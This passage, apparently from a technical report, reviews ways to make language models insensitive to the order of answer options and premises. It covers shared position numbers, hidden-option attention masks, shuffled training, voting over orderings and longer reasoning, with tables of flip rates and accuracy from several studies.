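The third approach builds order independence into the model. Attention computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so order can affect the output only through the position numbers attached to tokens and the causal mask. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduces Set-Based Prompting, which changes both. Each item in an unordered list starts from the same position number, and no item can attend to another.

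For example, take the question "Which city is in Italy?" with the options Rome and Lyon, and count each word as one token:

| Part of the prompt | Position numbers | Can attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Which city is in Italy? | 1 to 5 | The question so far |
| Rome | 6 | The question and itself |
| Lyon | 6 | The question and itself |
| Answer: | 7 | Everything |

The state at "Rome" is the same whether Rome comes first or second, because nothing it depends on has changed. The state at "Answer:" is a sum over the same terms in either order, so the answer must also be the same. This holds in every layer and for any number of options.

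Sharing position numbers is not enough by itself. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) gives an example similar to this one. Suppose the two statements in "Paris is great, London is awful" start from the same position number and all their tokens can attend to one another. The model then receives the same words at the same positions as in "London is great, Paris is awful", so it can't determine which city is great. If each statement can attend only to itself, "great" stays connected to the right city.

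Their method, Set-LLM, also removes the causal mask from the rest of the prompt, so the models need fine-tuning. Egressy and Stühmer report that it matched or beat ordinary models on four multiple-choice tests with the options in random order. Computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order of the terms, so the models have to run at higher numerical precision to give identical answers. Set-Based Prompting needs no training, but its prompts are unlike those the model was trained on, which can lower accuracy. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on such prompts significantly improves accuracy.

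*Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, October 2026) applied the same idea to decision models, which read a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option without generating text. The flip rates cover the original order and five others.

| Model | Flip rate, causal mask | Flip rate, options hidden | Accuracy, causal mask | Accuracy, options hidden |
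|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8.3% | 0.1% | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.2% | 1.2% | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |

The flip rates are slightly above zero, possibly because of rounding. Amit also tested the two changes separately on Gemma. Hiding the options from one another cut the flip rate from 8.3% to 3.8%. Restarting the position numbers without hiding the options raised it to 12.2% and lowered accuracy. With both changes, the flip rate was close to zero even when the training data had not been shuffled, so the architecture was responsible for the reduction.

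Answer options can be hidden from one another because each one answers the question separately, but premises often have to be combined. In the worked example from the section on model internals, forward order let the states at the two rules contain B and C. If the premises are hidden from one another, none of their states can contain any conclusion, so the tokens after the list have to do the whole derivation. When the model answers immediately, this is worse than putting the fact last, because in that order the state at the fact can draw on both rules. The model's accuracy would be the same in every order, but it might be low in all of them. The loss should be smaller if the model writes out its reasoning, because each new token can attend to all the premises.

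The tests of these methods use multiple-choice questions and similar decisions, so they don't show how large the loss would be. Even on these tasks, Amit notes that the ordinary mask can do better when the right choice depends on comparing the options directly. For documents that have to be combined, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues instead let all the prompt's tokens attend to one another. This kept the documents connected and cut the order effect by more than half, but the position numbers still encoded the order.

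### Eight remedies on one model

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models and tests differ. Liu, Go and colleagues applied eight remedies to the same decision model, which they built from Qwen3-1.7B and trained on 891,107 examples. They spread the correct answers evenly over the positions in the list so the model couldn't learn to prefer one position.

The table gives averages over seven tests. The drop is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy (right under every ordering tried).

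| Remedy | Average accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Correcting for a preference for certain positions | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| Adjusting the model's confidence at each position | 68.0% | 10.4 |
| Shuffled training, two passes through the data | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Shuffled training, four passes | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Averaging over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Averaging over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
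| Shortlisting options, then averaging over rotations | 68.5% | 0.0 |
| Reading each option without the question | 60.5% | 0.0 |
| Hiding options from one another, no retraining | 66.8% | 1.1 points less accurate, 0.0 drop |
| Hiding options from one another, with retraining | 67.9% | 0.0 |

The first two remedies apply the same correction to every question, and neither reduced the drop. Liu, Go and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity depends mostly on the particular question. This counts against the simple explanation that models favour the first or last option.

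Shuffled training reduced the drop by less than a point, whereas MEND removed a far larger effect. A likely reason is that MEND's models write out their steps, while a decision model has to answer in a single pass. The baseline had also already trained on balanced positions, so it had less position bias to remove. Shuffling did help compared with four passes through the data without it, which gave a drop of 14.2 points, but overfitting to repeated examples probably cancelled much of the benefit.

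The last three rows show how hiding parts of the prompt from one another affects accuracy. When the options could attend to the question but not to one another, retraining recovered all of the lost accuracy. When they couldn't attend to the question either, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. The loss was especially large on questions of the form "which of these is NOT", where accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. An option's representation can't reflect the negation if its tokens can't attend to the question. Hiding premises that depend on one another would presumably reduce accuracy in a similar way.

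The hidden-options model also took about as long to answer as the baseline (a median of 38.7 milliseconds versus 35.5 on one test). Averaging over eight orders took 81.3 milliseconds. The shortlisting method used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as the baseline.

Commercial decision models have the same problem. On one test of identifying what a customer wants, OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy under the worst ordering with 4 options, and 44.2% with 151.

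### Voting and thinking

Voting means asking the same question in several orders and taking the most common answer, which requires no access to the model's internals. Full order independence requires using every order, and ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders. Using a few random orders only reduces the sensitivity. On a test with ten options, Liu, Go and colleagues still measured a drop of 7.8 points after averaging over eight orders.

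Voting also favours whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. If a model answers a true-or-false puzzle correctly under 80% of orderings and its answers are independent, a vote over five random orderings is right 94% of the time. If it is correct under only 40% of orderings, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once. Voting on shuffled premises can't reproduce the advantage of forward order, because a random shuffle of 12 rules almost never produces that order. The paraphrase vote in MEND's comparison made accuracy nearly equal in all three orders, but lowered it from 77.6% to 64.6% on problems that had started in forward order.

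Thinking longer works better, according to most of the evidence. It nearly closed Gemini 3 Flash's gap in Ok and Lee's experiment, and GPT-5.4 at high effort almost never changed its answers to the queue puzzles. A model that thinks can restate the premises in the order it needs, which combines the benefits of sorting and repetition in a single call. It can also skip irrelevant premises without deleting them, so it can return to one it overlooked at first.

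Thinking takes longer than repeating the prompt, because the model has to write its thinking one token at a time but can process a repeated prompt in parallel. Leviathan and colleagues measured much longer response times whenever reasoning was on. Decision models can't use thinking, since they write no text. Thinking also doesn't always reduce order sensitivity. DeepSeek Reasoner changed its answers after reordering more often than DeepSeek Chat did, and Liu, Go and colleagues cite Wang's *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) as an exception to the finding that long reasoning reduces the preference for certain positions.
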